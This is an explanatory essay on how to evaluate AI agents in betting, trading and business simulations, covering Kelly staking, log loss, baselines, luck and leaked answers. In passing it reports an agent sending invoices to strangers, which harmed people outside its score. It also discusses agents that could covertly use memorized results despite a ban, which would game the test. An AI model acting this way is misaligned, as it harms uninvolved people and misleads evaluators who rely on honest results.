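A model that accepts $80 instead of the gamble should stake about 10% of its bankroll on every toss, whether it has just won or lost. An evaluator can test this prediction by asking the model the question, letting it play 300 tosses and comparing its stakes with those implied by its answer.

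A poor match seems likely for three reasons. The calculation assumes that the owner has only the $200 or $50, but a model may imagine an owner with other savings. A single question also lacks the conditions that seem to change agents' behaviour in long runs, such as a string of losses or a large reserve. Finally, people in the ergodicity-breaking experiment were less averse to risk when gambles added fixed sums. If models resemble them, a question about small fixed sums could mislead an evaluator about how a model would run a business that reinvests its profits.

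The wording of a task can affect how much risk a model takes as much as any stable attitude to risk does. In Lee and colleagues' slot-machine experiment, models bet more when instructed to set a goal or maximise their rewards.

An agent's written plans do not reliably predict what it will do. In FM-Bench, Opus 4.8 described the right use for its cash but did not act on it. In the startup simulation YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took on too much instead, accepting four tasks just after writing a rule to do one at a time. An agent's answer to a hypothetical question is probably weaker evidence of how it will act than a plan it wrote for its own use.

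Of three models compared across two long tests, CEO-Bench and FM-Bench, two appeared to behave consistently. Opus 4.8 was passive and held a large reserve in both, which suggests a lasting tendency. Gemini 3 Flash kept little idle cash in FM-Bench and ran out of money in every CEO-Bench run, which also suggests one. But GLM-5.2, one of the biggest hoarders in FM-Bench, went bankrupt in two of its three CEO-Bench runs. Three models are too few for a conclusion, especially since an agent can hoard cash at one point and overspend at another.

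### When caution is right

Agents usually handle other people's money, and an owner who depends on their savings and cannot start another run may prefer a lower return to a larger risk of ruin. The owner can express this preference as a limit on losses, such as at most a 5% chance of ever losing half the starting bankroll. By Thorp's approximation, the agent should then bet about 38% of the Kelly stake, which keeps about 61% of the maximum growth rate. If it bets only 10% of the Kelly stake, the chance of ever losing half falls to about one in 500,000, but the agent keeps only 19% of the maximum growth rate. The second policy is too cautious for this owner because it gives up growth for far more safety than they asked for.

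The right amount of risk also depends on what else the owner has. Suppose a company owns 1,000 small shops, each run by an agent that bets ten times on its own coin, which wins 60% of the time. The company's total grows by a factor of about 1.5 if every agent stakes 20% of its shop's money on each bet, and by a factor of about 2.2 if every agent stakes 40%, even though the typical shop then loses a little. An owner with only one shop should prefer the 20% stake, but the company can choose 40% because gains at its lucky shops cover losses at the others.

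That protection depends on the shops failing independently. If all 1,000 agents use the same model and trust the same dishonest supplier, they can all lose their money at once, and the company is then in the same position as an owner with one shop.

Some actions can also harm people whose losses don't appear in the agent's balance. Qwen 3.8 sent invoices to strangers, and its score did not count the effect on them. An agent that had stayed idle would also have earned nothing, and Bottleneck Labs would have had no invoices to cancel.

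## Telling a lack of skill from poor risk management

In one run of KellyBench, the football betting test, a Kimi K2.5 agent was at one point up 70% on its starting £220. It won 62% of its bets, the highest share in any run. In mid-December it stopped using its forecasting program. Its tool calls then broke down, and it finished the season with £25. An evaluator who saw only the final balance might conclude that the agent could not forecast football. Its win rate doesn't prove that it could, because a bettor who backs only strong favourites wins most bets and can still lose money.

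An agent's final balance depends on at least four abilities: forecasting, judging whether its forecasts are better than the market's, choosing stakes, and placing the bets as planned. A weak forecaster may need better data, while an agent that bets too much may need only a limit on its stakes, and neither change would fix a broken tool call.

### Scoring the forecasts separately

An evaluator can record the agent's probabilities before each bet and score them without looking at how much money the agent won or lost. A common score is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% for the actual outcome scores 0.11, 50% scores 0.69, and 10% scores 2.30. Log loss is a "proper" score, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe (*Who has the best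 probabilities?*, 2025).

Log loss also has a direct connection to money. Suppose a bettor always stakes the full Kelly amount and the odds include no bookmaker's margin. Each bet then multiplies the bankroll by the bettor's probability for the actual outcome, divided by the market's. If the bettor gives a team 60% and the market gives it 50%, the bankroll grows by 20% when the team wins and shrinks by 20% when it doesn't. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives the growth rate per bet, which Grady and colleagues write as

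g = D(p\*‖q) − D(p\*‖p)

Here p\* stands for the true probabilities, q for the market's and p for the agent's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(true probability / forecast probability) weighted by each outcome's true probability. It is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for any other. The bankroll therefore grows only if the agent's forecasts are closer to the truth than the market's.

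For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, even odds imply a market forecast of 50%, which has a divergence of 0.0201. An agent that forecasts 55% has a divergence of 0.0051, so its money grows at the difference, a rate of 0.0150 per toss. After 300 tosses, it typically has 91 times its starting money.

*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that if several forecasters all use Kelly betting, each one's share of the total money changes just as Bayes' theorem would change the probability that this forecaster's model is the right one. The final balance would then be a forecast score. Real agents stake in many different ways, so their balances don't measure forecasting skill alone.

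Grady and colleagues compared each model's log loss with the market's on the bets the agents placed. A positive gap (the model's log loss minus the market's) means the agent forecast worse than the market. The fourth column below uses this gap to estimate how much of the bankroll full Kelly stakes would have left at odds without a margin.

| Model | Log-loss gap | Bets per run | Left after full Kelly stakes | Actually left, on average |
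|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.016 | 115 | 16% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.016 | 202 | 4% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | +0.054 | 221 | under 0.01% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.068 | 360 | under 0.01% | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.080 | 178 | under 0.01% | 10% |

The estimates are rough, but they show that even a gap of 0.016 can lose a lot of money for an agent that sizes its bets as if its forecasts were correct. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 kept about nine tenths of their money largely because they bet much less than they would have by sizing their bets this way.

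The gaps probably make the forecasts look worse than they were across all matches. An agent bets when its probability is higher than the market's, which is also when it is most likely to have overestimated a team. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring a forecast for every match, whether or not the agent bets on it.

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) did this for events on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Every model received the same news and market prices and gave a probability for each possible outcome. The test covered 1,367 events that were decided by October 2025. Because a separate search agent had collected the news, differences between the scores reflect how the models used information, not how well they found it. But a model could match the market's score by copying its prices, so a score close to the market's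 is not evidence of skill.

Evaluators can also score abilities separately in a business simulation. In CEO-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated software company, Chen and colleagues know which advertising channel works best for each group of customers, but the agent has to work it out from sales records. Random choice would put 20% of the advertising money into the best channel. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put in more than that, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put in less. This share measures how well an agent learns from its records, even if the company later goes bankrupt for another reason.

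### Accurate forecasts that lose money

A good forecast score does not guarantee a profit. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible outcomes.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market's probability | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Forecaster's probability | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| True probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |

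The forecaster beats the market on the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Yet a forecaster who follows the Kelly formula loses 28% of the bankroll on average. Gu and colleagues explain that the formula treats the forecast as true, but this forecast is very far from the truth.

The growth identity does predict this loss, because it depends on log loss, not the Brier score. Log loss heavily penalises the forecaster for giving only 4% to the most likely outcome. The forecaster's expected log loss is 2.73, much worse than the market's 2.09. Evaluators should therefore use log loss to judge how an agent's forecasts would do with Kelly stakes.

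The opposite can also happen. In another of their examples, which is equivalent to the biased coin, the true probability is 60%, the market price implies 50% and the forecaster estimates 90%. The forecaster is further from the truth than the market, and full Kelly stakes of 80% of the bankroll typically lose a quarter of it per toss. But a quarter of that stake, 20% of the bankroll, is the right amount for a 60% coin. The forecaster backs the right side and only needs to bet less.

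So an agent that forecasts worse than the market may still contribute something useful. Its score does not show whether it would make money with smaller stakes or only lose it more slowly.

### Re-staking the same forecasts

An evaluator can tell a lack of skill from poor risk management by applying different staking rules to the agent's recorded forecasts. Suppose an agent makes 100 bets at decimal odds of 1.90 and believes that each has a 60% chance of winning. The full Kelly stake for that belief is 15.6% of the bankroll, and a quarter of it is 3.9%. The table shows the typical final balance, as a percentage of the starting money, for three possible true probabilities. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any test.

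| True chance of winning | Full Kelly | Quarter Kelly | No bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 77% | 100% |
| 55% | 67% | 111% | 100% |
| 60% | 300% | 161% | 100% |

If the true chance is 55%, the agent has an edge but overestimates it. Full Kelly stakes lose a third of the money, while quarter Kelly stakes make a profit from the same forecasts. If the true chance is 50%, smaller stakes reduce the loss but never produce a profit. With enough bets, recalculating the results with smaller stakes can distinguish an agent that bets too much on a real edge from one that has no edge.

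Re-staking can also reveal mistakes in execution. The evaluator calculates the final balance under a cautious rule and under the rule the agent said it would follow, then compares both with the actual balance. Suppose the true chance is 50%, and the agent planned to use full Kelly stakes but finished with nothing because it mistyped a stake. With the same forecasts, quarter Kelly stakes would have lost 23% of the money and full Kelly stakes would have lost 85%. The evaluator can therefore attribute 23 percentage points of the loss to the forecasts, 62 to the choice of full Kelly stakes, and 15 to the typing mistake. This split depends on which cautious rule the evaluator chooses, so it is not the only way to divide the loss.

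Gu and colleagues applied different betting rules to thousands of forecasts by AI models. Kelly stakes performed poorly, as did betting on the outcome whose forecast differed most from the market price. Only a family of rules they call proper betting reliably turned accuracy into profit. In the version that matches the Brier score, the bettor buys or sells contracts in proportion to the difference between the forecast and the price. In the three-outcome example, the forecaster might sell 32 contracts on outcome A, buy 44 on B and sell 12 on C. If each contract pays $1, these trades earn $14 on average, while Kelly stakes lose money on the same forecast.

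They prove that this rule has a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster beats the market on the matching score, as long as trading hardly moves the price. The theorem does not cover ruin, and their work leaves out drawdown limits and capital allocation. They also traded real money on the exchange Kalshi for a month and describe the results as encouraging. One of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm, and Kalshi benefits when people trade.

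Applying the same betting rule to every forecaster makes their returns easier to compare. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) did this for the 2024 American elections by simulating a trader who used each forecaster's predictions to bet at Kalshi's prices. In the national presidential race and the closest states, the forecasters ranked in the same order by return as by Brier score, with exchanges first, bookmakers next and models based on polls last. In the Senate races, most returns were close to zero because the forecasters largely agreed with the market and the trader staked little, so those returns were not a sign of poor forecasting.

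Re-staking doesn't work well when the record is incomplete. The GLM-5 agent that went broke on matchday 76 made no forecasts for the rest of the season, so nobody can calculate what a smaller stake would have earned over all 120 matchdays. An agent with more money left might also have studied different matches or changed its program at a different time. And an evaluator who tries many staking rules will find some that would have profited by chance.

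### Giving the agent the true odds

Another way to separate stakes from forecasts is to tell the agent the true probability. An agent that knows a coin's bias has nothing to forecast, so a poor result must come from its stakes, its execution or bad luck. Nearly three in ten players in Haghani and Dewey's coin game went bust even though the instructions stated the coin's bias.

Such a test should vary the chance of winning, because an agent that always stakes 20% would bet the correct Kelly stake on the 60% coin without any skill. At even odds, the Kelly stake is 40% for a 70% chance of winning, 80% for a 90% chance, and nothing for a chance of 50% or less. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports a betting task in which people raised their stakes considerably as their chances improved, while language models changed theirs much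 less. Claude consistently bet more than 60% and GPT generally less than 50%. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, but newer agents could also bet too much on poor chances and too little on good ones.

An agent that doubts the stated odds may bet less for that reason, so the evaluator should ask it what it thinks the probability is. After the coin game, Haghani and Dewey asked the players whether the coin really had a 60% bias towards heads, and only 75% of those who answered said that it did.

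An agent may fail because it does not understand how to reach its goal or because it has a different goal. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) has a method for telling these apart. Before measuring how a model balances two conflicting goals, such as efficiency and equality when assigning work, it tests whether the model can do the task with only one clear goal. It also measures how consistent the model's choices are. If a model cannot assign work efficiently even when efficiency is the only goal, an inefficient assignment is weak evidence of how much it values equality.

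An evaluator could test attitudes to risk in the same way. The agent would first play the coin game with an instruction to maximise its average log wealth, for which 20% is the right stake. It would then play with the vaguer instruction to make as much money as possible. An agent that stakes 20% in the first game and 50% in the second can calculate the stake but interprets the second goal as a reason to take more risk. An agent that stakes 50% in both either miscalculates the stake or fails to follow the instruction.

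A test with known odds leaves out estimating the odds, which is the hardest part of real betting. An agent could size its bets perfectly on a coin with known odds and still go broke betting on football because it is too confident in its forecasts.

### Comparing agents with baselines

If every model loses money, the task may be too hard. Baselines can help interpret such losses. The simplest baseline is to do almost nothing, which in KellyBench would have beaten every model's average result.

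Grady and colleagues also compared the models with other strategies.

| Strategy | Return | Number of bets |
|---|---|---|
| Human with football modelling experience | +5.1% | 39 |
| AI researcher new to betting | −4.3% | 140 |
| GPT-5.4, average of five runs | −7.9% | 115 |
| Dixon-Coles model | −15.4% | 249 |

Dixon-Coles is a statistical model from 1997 that estimates each team's strength from past results, giving more weight to recent matches. It did better than three of the five AI models, but GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 lost less. Grady and colleagues write at one point that it beat all five, but their own figures contradict this.

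The model's 15.4% loss does not necessarily mean that its forecasts were worse than GPT-5.4's. A bettor with no edge who loses 5% of each stake on average would typically lose that much over 249 bets, each of little more than 1% of the bankroll. Larger stakes on the same forecasts would have led to a larger loss. Because a baseline's return also depends on both its forecasts and its stakes, a fair comparison would give the baseline and the agents the same staking rule.

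The experienced human made a profit, so making money on this task is possible, but one season's profit is weak evidence that a skilled person could do so reliably. The human's own probabilities implied a 38% chance that the strategy would lose money over its 39 bets. Both people also had a week to build their models.

The rule-based program in CEO-Bench finished with $15.8 million, which is stronger evidence that the task can be done. It never researches the market, negotiates or forecasts, so an agent can make a large profit without being good at any of these. But a simple profitable policy may still be hard to find. Chen and colleagues picked this program as the best of 24 versions, whereas an agent has one chance to find good settings while spending from its balance.

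Running all 24 versions on new seeds would show how much of the $15.8 million came from picking the best one. If most versions still made millions, agents that went bankrupt would have missed a large set of workable policies. If only one did, its success would be better evidence about the search than about how the agents managed risk.

### Changing one thing at a time

Baselines differ from agents in many ways at once, so an evaluator can learn more about causes by changing one part of the test and rerunning the same model. Lee and colleagues did this with their slot machine, on which every bet loses money on average. They gave the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B a little more freedom in each version.

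| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt |
|---|---|
| The game sets $70 every round | 2% |
| The model picks once, up to $70, and keeps that stake | 5% |
| The model picks every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model picks every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Letting the model choose its stake had little effect on bankruptcies, as did raising the limit. Bankruptcies rose sharply when the model could change its stake after seeing a result. Comparing only the first and last versions would have shown that more freedom led to bankruptcy, but not that the freedom to change stakes was mainly responsible.

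Fixing the stake also changed how long the model played. It usually stopped at its first loss with a fixed stake, but played about 16 rounds when it could choose its stake. A player who has lost $70 of its $100 can't place another $70 bet, so the fixed stake itself limits how long the game can last. An evaluator could separate poorly chosen stakes from a failure to stop by requiring the same number of rounds in every version.

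Grady and colleagues tried several changes in KellyBench with Opus 4.6. They first wrote a scoring rubric with people who had worked at quantitative betting funds. The rubric has 45 criteria, worth up to 52 points in total, for good practice such as using fractional Kelly stakes, treating promoted teams differently and allowing for strategies that look profitable by chance. Opus 4.6 had the highest average of the five models, with 26.5% of the points, followed by GPT-5.4 (22.3%), GLM-5 (17.3%), Kimi K2.5 (12.7%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (8.8%). The experienced human scored 73.1%.

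Runs with higher scores went bankrupt less often, at a rate of about 8% for runs with 11 to 18 points and about 55% for runs with five or fewer. Some of this difference arises because the rubric awards points for careful staking, so the total score cannot show whether better forecasts or better stakes prevented ruin. Separate totals for the forecasting and staking criteria would help distinguish the two.

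When the researchers showed Opus 4.6 the rubric before three new runs, its rubric score rose to 55.0% and its average return improved from −11.2% to −0.7%. When they instead gave it a research report and more than 30 academic papers, it used Dixon-Coles more often, but its rubric score stayed the same and its average balance fell. Runs in the Claude Code harness also ended with less money, but a label on the researchers' chart indicates that these runs included the papers too, so they do not test the harness alone.

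The contrast suggests that Opus 4.6 could carry out more of a good strategy than it chose on its own. The papers contained much of the relevant knowledge, but the model had to work out which advice mattered, whereas the rubric specified this.

It is harder to know why the return improved. The rubric covers forecasting, staking and promoted teams, so showing it to the model changed all three at once. A return of −0.7% is also almost the same as the −0.5% from losing a penny on every matchday. Opus 4.6 may have made better forecasts or just bet much less. Comparing the log loss and the average stake in the two sets of runs would show which.

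A cleaner experiment would have four versions, with the agent using either its own forecasts or ones supplied by the evaluator, and either setting its own stakes or following a fixed rule. If the fixed rule prevented most of the losses whichever forecasts the agent used, poor staking would be the main problem. At about $2,000 a run for a model like GPT-5.4, five runs of each version would cost about $40,000. Recalculating the stakes on forecasts from earlier runs costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to do that first.

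### Did weak forecasts cause the losses in KellyBench?

Grady and colleagues conclude that poor risk management often made the losses worse but that the "fundamental driver" was forecasts less accurate than the market's. There is good evidence for this. All five models had a positive log-loss gap, and the models with larger gaps lost more money. Some agents also did badly even with careful staking, such as the GLM-5 agent that went broke using quarter Kelly stakes.

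The main objection is that an agent without an edge can almost stop betting. Weak forecasts explain why an agent makes no profit, but they don't force it to lose more than a few pence. To lose half its money, it also has to believe in an edge it doesn't have, or bet without checking for one. Checking was possible, as the GPT-5.4 agent that switched to penny bets showed. It made about 160 tool calls to build its forecasting program before its first bet, and later found that the program's log loss was 0.974, slightly worse than the market's 0.971.

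The log-loss gaps also depend on judgement more than they appear to. The agents could see the bookmakers' odds, so any of them could have matched the market's forecasts by copying the odds. An agent does worse than the market only when it replaces those forecasts with its own. One Gemini 3.1 Pro agent trained a program only on bookmakers' odds, and according to Grady and colleagues, the program added noise to the information already in the odds. The agent used it for the rest of the season and lost 64% of its money. The program's forecasts were poor, but the agent's more expensive mistake was to trust them over the odds.

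One argument for the researchers' conclusion is that recognising a false edge takes much of the same statistical skill as making a good forecast. The experienced human designed about 260 features (inputs to the model) and kept fewer than 10. If all 260 had been worthless, about 13 would still have passed a test that lets through one worthless feature in 20, so the human used stricter tests. Most of the AI agents ran only basic tests on past seasons, often found a profit there, and then did worse with real bets. An agent that can't test its forecasts properly will also struggle to know how much to stake on them.

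An agent can protect itself from poor forecasts without becoming a better forecaster by moving its probabilities towards the market's before calculating the stake, as the horse-racing bettor Bill Benter did. Suppose a bet at odds of 1.90 has a true chance of 50%, and the market forecasts 50% but the agent forecasts 60%. If the agent gives its own forecast a weight of one quarter, its new estimate is 52.5%. That is just below the 52.6% needed to break even after the bookmaker's margin, so it doesn't bet. Reducing only the stake would make the bet smaller without preventing it. With quarter Kelly stakes on its original forecast, the agent would typically lose 23% of its bankroll over 100 such bets.

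The most convincing explanation is that none of the models made money on average because their forecasts were weak, and that misplaced confidence in those forecasts caused much of the size of the losses. Staking and execution errors also ruined some agents that might otherwise have survived, such as the Kimi K2.5 agent that accidentally bet 98% of its money.

An experiment could test the part about confidence. After every matchday, the evaluator would show the agent its own log loss next to the market's. If agents with a worse log loss than the market's then cut their stakes to pennies, they had lacked information about their edge. Some probably would not cut them, since the GLM-5 agent had already identified what was wrong with its forecasts in three accurate critiques of its own strategy and still kept betting on those forecasts.

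## What a final balance proves: luck, leaked answers and flawed simulations

One football season is far too short to show whether an agent can beat the bookmakers. Suppose an agent has a true edge of 3% and makes equal bets at roughly even odds, so the profit on each bet has a standard deviation of about one stake. To detect that edge four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, an evaluator needs

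n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1 / 0.03)² ≈ 8,700 bets

A Premier League season has 380 matches, so an agent that bet once on each would need about 23 seasons to show a 3% edge. A 10% edge would take only about 780 bets. Long shots need more bets because their returns vary more. At odds of 8.0 the standard deviation is about 2.7 stakes, and detecting a 3% edge takes about seven times as many bets as those 23 seasons provide.

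After 380 bets, the agent with a 3% edge still has a 28% chance of having lost money. An agent that loses 5% of each stake on average, about the bookmaker's margin in KellyBench, has a 16% chance of having made a profit. A profit is therefore only weak evidence of an edge. If one agent in ten had the 3% edge and the other nine lost 5% of each stake on average, two thirds of the profitable seasons would belong to agents without an edge.

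### One season played many times

All KellyBench runs replay the 2023–24 season. Grady and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how much luck affected Claude Opus 4.6. They built 50,000 imaginary seasons, picking one of the model's five runs at random for each season and then drawing every matchday's return at random from that run. About a third of these seasons made a profit, although the model lost 11.2% on average.

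That third is not the model's chance of making a profit in another year, because every imaginary season draws on the same matches, with the same surprise results and the same three promoted teams. The method also shuffles the matchdays, which removes any link between a losing spell and the agent's later decisions.

Grady and colleagues warn that their comparison of models may overstate significance, because it pools the matchday returns from all five runs of each model and those runs share one schedule. For example, when Burnley lost 3–0 to Manchester City, every agent that had backed Burnley lost money. If the returns of any two runs have a correlation of 0.5, five runs provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand runs provide only about as much as two. Even with pooling, the gap between GPT-5.4, which lost 7.9%, and GLM-5, which lost 51.6%, falls just short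 of significance (p = 0.057).

Repeated runs show how much a model's behaviour varies when the market history stays the same. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models trade 56 large American stocks in simulations of 2020, 2022 and 2026. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed had returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run of each could easily have ranked them in the wrong order. But repeating a run does not create a new market history, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*. An evaluator therefore needs to test several periods as well as repeat the runs.

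### Random traders and rising markets

Another way to judge a balance is to compare it with what an unskilled agent would have earned. The blog post *Zero alpha* (magnusross, 2025) made this comparison during Alpha Arena, the cryptocurrency contest. A week before the end, two of the six models had more than doubled their $10,000. A program that traded the same assets at random, with similar leverage and frequency, did as well as the best model in about 10% of cases.

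Even 10% may make the result look too impressive, because the best model was the best of six. If 10% is the chance that one random trader does that well, at least one of six independent random traders will do so 47% of the time. Both leading models then lost most of their gains, and by the end none of the six models' results stood out from random trading. Seventeen days are too few to show whether the models had skill.

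In the stock market, an agent can also make money just by owning shares while prices rise. To separate this from skill, Wang fitted each run's daily returns to an equation:

return above cash = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise

The b terms measure how much the portfolio moves with the whole market, small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. Alpha is the remaining return, which might reflect good stock picking. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because a year of returns leaves a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, so an agent's alpha would have to be roughly 14% a year to be statistically significant. The average alpha across all the runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

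The agents typically kept about half their money in cash, which made them look skilful or unskilful depending on the year. In 2022 an American index fund lost 18.6%, and all six models lost less on average. In 2026 the fund gained 12.1%, and all six earned less. An evaluator who tested the agents on only one of these years would have misjudged their skill.

Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random stock from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent without skill should land, on average, at the 50th percentile of these random versions. The agents landed at the 54th. Seven runs finished above the 95th percentile, and nearly as many, six, finished below the 5th.

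*From Knowing to Doing*, the test on Chinese shares, broke returns down differently and found much the same. In its longest simulation, from January 2024 to April 2026, Qwen3.6-Plus made 85% while the market index rose 37%. Movements in the market and in broad styles of stock accounted for all the model's average profit, and its choice of individual stocks reduced its return by 0.7 points. Nine of the ten models lost money through stock selection. Selection still explains most of the differences between models. It reduced the worst model's return by 78 points, while the contributions from the market and from styles each varied by less than 20 points. The ranking therefore gave some information about ability, but mostly about which models picked stocks badly.

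### What to report beside the balance

A test report should give every run, the median, the worst run, the ruin rate with an interval, and the drawdown. The table's examples come from CEO-Bench, which simulates a software company, and from KellyBench.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Every run | GPT-5.6 Sol finished CEO-Bench with $11.3 million once and went bankrupt twice |
| Median | Nothing for those three runs, although their mean is $3.8 million |
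| Worst run | GPT-5.4 lost 7.9% on average in KellyBench but 32.9% in its worst run |
| Ruin rate with interval | None of GPT-5.4's five KellyBench runs, which is compatible with a true rate of 0% to 52% |
| Drawdown | GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million at one point in CEO-Bench, but none of its runs ended with more than $33,000 |

Chen and colleagues publish all three runs of each model, but their main chart and ranking use the best one. A model with a one-in-three chance of a huge success on each run has a 70% chance of at least one such success across three runs and an 87% chance across five. Its best result therefore improves with more runs even though its ability stays the same. The median does not improve in this way.

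The ruin rate needs an interval because five runs are too few to estimate it precisely. GPT-5.4 survived all five of its KellyBench runs, but even with a true ruin rate of 52%, it would have a 2.5% chance (0.48⁵) of doing so. Its 95% interval therefore runs from 0% to 52%. Gemini 3.1 Pro went bankrupt in three of its five runs, for an interval of 15% to 95%. The two intervals overlap widely, so the bankruptcy counts can't establish that GPT-5.4 was safer.

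An evaluator would need 36 runs without a bankruptcy to bring the upper limit down to 10%. At Grady and colleagues' estimate of $2,000 a run, that would cost $72,000 and still cover only one season. The record of stakes is cheaper evidence. GPT-5.4 mostly staked between 4% and 8% of its bankroll. Even at 8%, an agent would have to lose 28 bets in a row, or have a longer bad spell with some wins, to lose 90% of its money.

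Reports should also list the versions of an agent that the researchers tried and dropped. According to Xu and colleagues, the developers of FinMem, a trading agent, chose its attitude to risk by picking the setting that earned the most during the test itself. Such choices can have a large effect. Suppose researchers try 12 versions of an agent, run each one five times, and none has any skill. If luck gives the returns of single runs a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the version with the best average will show a profit of about 15%, and the best single run a profit of about 46%.

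Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of trading agents and found none that corrected its results for the number of versions tried. Of the ten studies that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight ran no continuous test of a year or longer. Xu and colleagues chose the 18 studies by hand, so these counts may not represent the field.

### Results the agent remembers

When a test replays a past season or market, the model may also have read about the results during training, and more runs can't solve that problem. KellyBench replays the 2023–24 football season, which ended before any of its models were trained. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, which suggested betting on City and on a high score. It added that it had to rely on a forecasting model instead, which it did.

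Grady and colleagues believe that the agents obeyed the ban on betting by intuition, but an agent could use its memory of the season without mentioning it. The season averaged an unusually high 3.28 goals per match, against a historical average of 2.67. If goals follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, that raises the share of matches with more than 2.5 goals from 50% to 64%. An agent that remembered the high scoring could build a program that predicted more goals and present it as an ordinary modelling choice. Every model lost money on average, so memory can't have helped them much so far, but it will be harder to rule out if a later model makes a profit. Grady and colleagues plan to switch to live matches once models start to do well.

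Wang found direct evidence that models memorize stock prices. Without providing any data, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For periods after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance. But the model did not always use what it had memorized. When it was given price data, adding the companies' names did not improve its forecasts.

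A companion study, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), found a case where memory probably did make money. Agents traded just before 598 company earnings announcements, once with the company's name and once without. When it saw the names, an agent built on a Gemini model earned 0.33% per announcement made before the end of its training and lost 0.26% per announcement made afterward.

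Many encouraging results come from past data. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* reported that all eight of the bank's agents had beaten both a standard portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds and the bank's own rule-based program. These eight successes may not be independent evidence, because agents that trade the same history can all profit from the same rally, and models whose training data covers a crash can all avoid it. JPMorgan's strategists cautioned that the simulations do not prove that AI can consistently beat the market.

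One remedy is to hide what the model might recognise. *From Knowing to Doing*, by researchers at Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, replaced stock names with codes such as "asset_0006" and real dates with day numbers. The researchers then asked ten models to work out the original stocks and dates. Given five guesses, the best model identified the stock in 10.2% of cases, and no model identified both the stock and the approximate date in more than 1.5%.

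Hiding company names and dates changed how the agent reasoned but had little effect on its returns. With names visible, Step-3.5-Flash justified purchases by calling one company a "liquor leader" and mentioning a price jump on a particular date, although the test supplied only prices and trading volumes. With names hidden, it wrote about recent returns and volatility. In a version with no market data, it still traded when given real names, losing 0.16%, but kept all its money in cash when given only codes. When the agent could look up data freely, its median return was −2.1% with real names and dates and −1.8% without them.

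Hiding names also removes knowledge that an agent may use legitimately, such as what a company makes. Testing only on dates after the end of a model's training avoids this, but the available test period is short and shrinks with each new model. Xu and colleagues note that a worse result on later dates doesn't prove that the earlier one came from memory, because the market may have changed too. Combining both methods, as Wang's earnings study does, gives better evidence. If names help an agent before the end of its training but not afterwards, memory is the most likely reason.

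Agents in a live test can't know the results in advance, but a new model can never trade live on the same days as an older one. A model can also remember how a test works. 新智元 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the benchmark's published paper how Vending-Bench calculates demand. Running the simulation with new random numbers would not remove that knowledge.

### Leaks in the test itself

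A simulation can leak future information even to a model that has memorized nothing. Suppose a company publishes good earnings at 16:05, five minutes after the stock market closes. If a test matches news to prices by date, an agent can read the headline and buy at that day's closing price, before the market has reacted. Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys after good company news and bets on a fall after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when it had to trade at the next opening price after publication.

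Wang also tested a way to find such leaks. The check picks a day, replaces all later prices and headlines with random ones, and looks for changes in what the agent saw up to that day. Wang planted 48 leaks in recorded runs. The original check caught 36 and missed the rest because it examined days on which the agent made no decision. It caught all 48 once it examined decision days.

The choice of stocks can also leak the future. Wang's 56 stocks are large companies today, so they include firms that grew after 2020. Holding equal amounts of all 56 through 2020 returned 40.1%, while the index fund returned 17.2%. An agent buying from this list at random would have seemed to beat the market.

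Agents can make similar mistakes when they test their own strategies. In seven of KellyBench's 25 runs, the answers leaked into the agent's forecasting program or its test on past seasons. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* describes an experiment by Everesteer that isolates one way this happens. Agents had to rank futures contracts by their volatility-adjusted returns over the next 20 days. Everesteer hid the names and dates, then compared each agent's score on private data with its score on validation days, which are used to check a strategy before its final test.

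When the validation days were chosen at random, the validation score exceeded the private one by more than 0.2 in 26 of 28 runs. This is a large difference because the score is a rank correlation. Random selection inflates the score because neighbouring days share most of their answer. A 20-day return that starts on Monday and one that starts on Tuesday have 19 days in common, so training data that includes Monday and Wednesday almost contains Tuesday's result. When the validation days were in chronological order, the median validation score over 115 runs was slightly below the private one. When the instructions also required a gap between the groups of days, no validation score exceeded the private one by more than 0.049.

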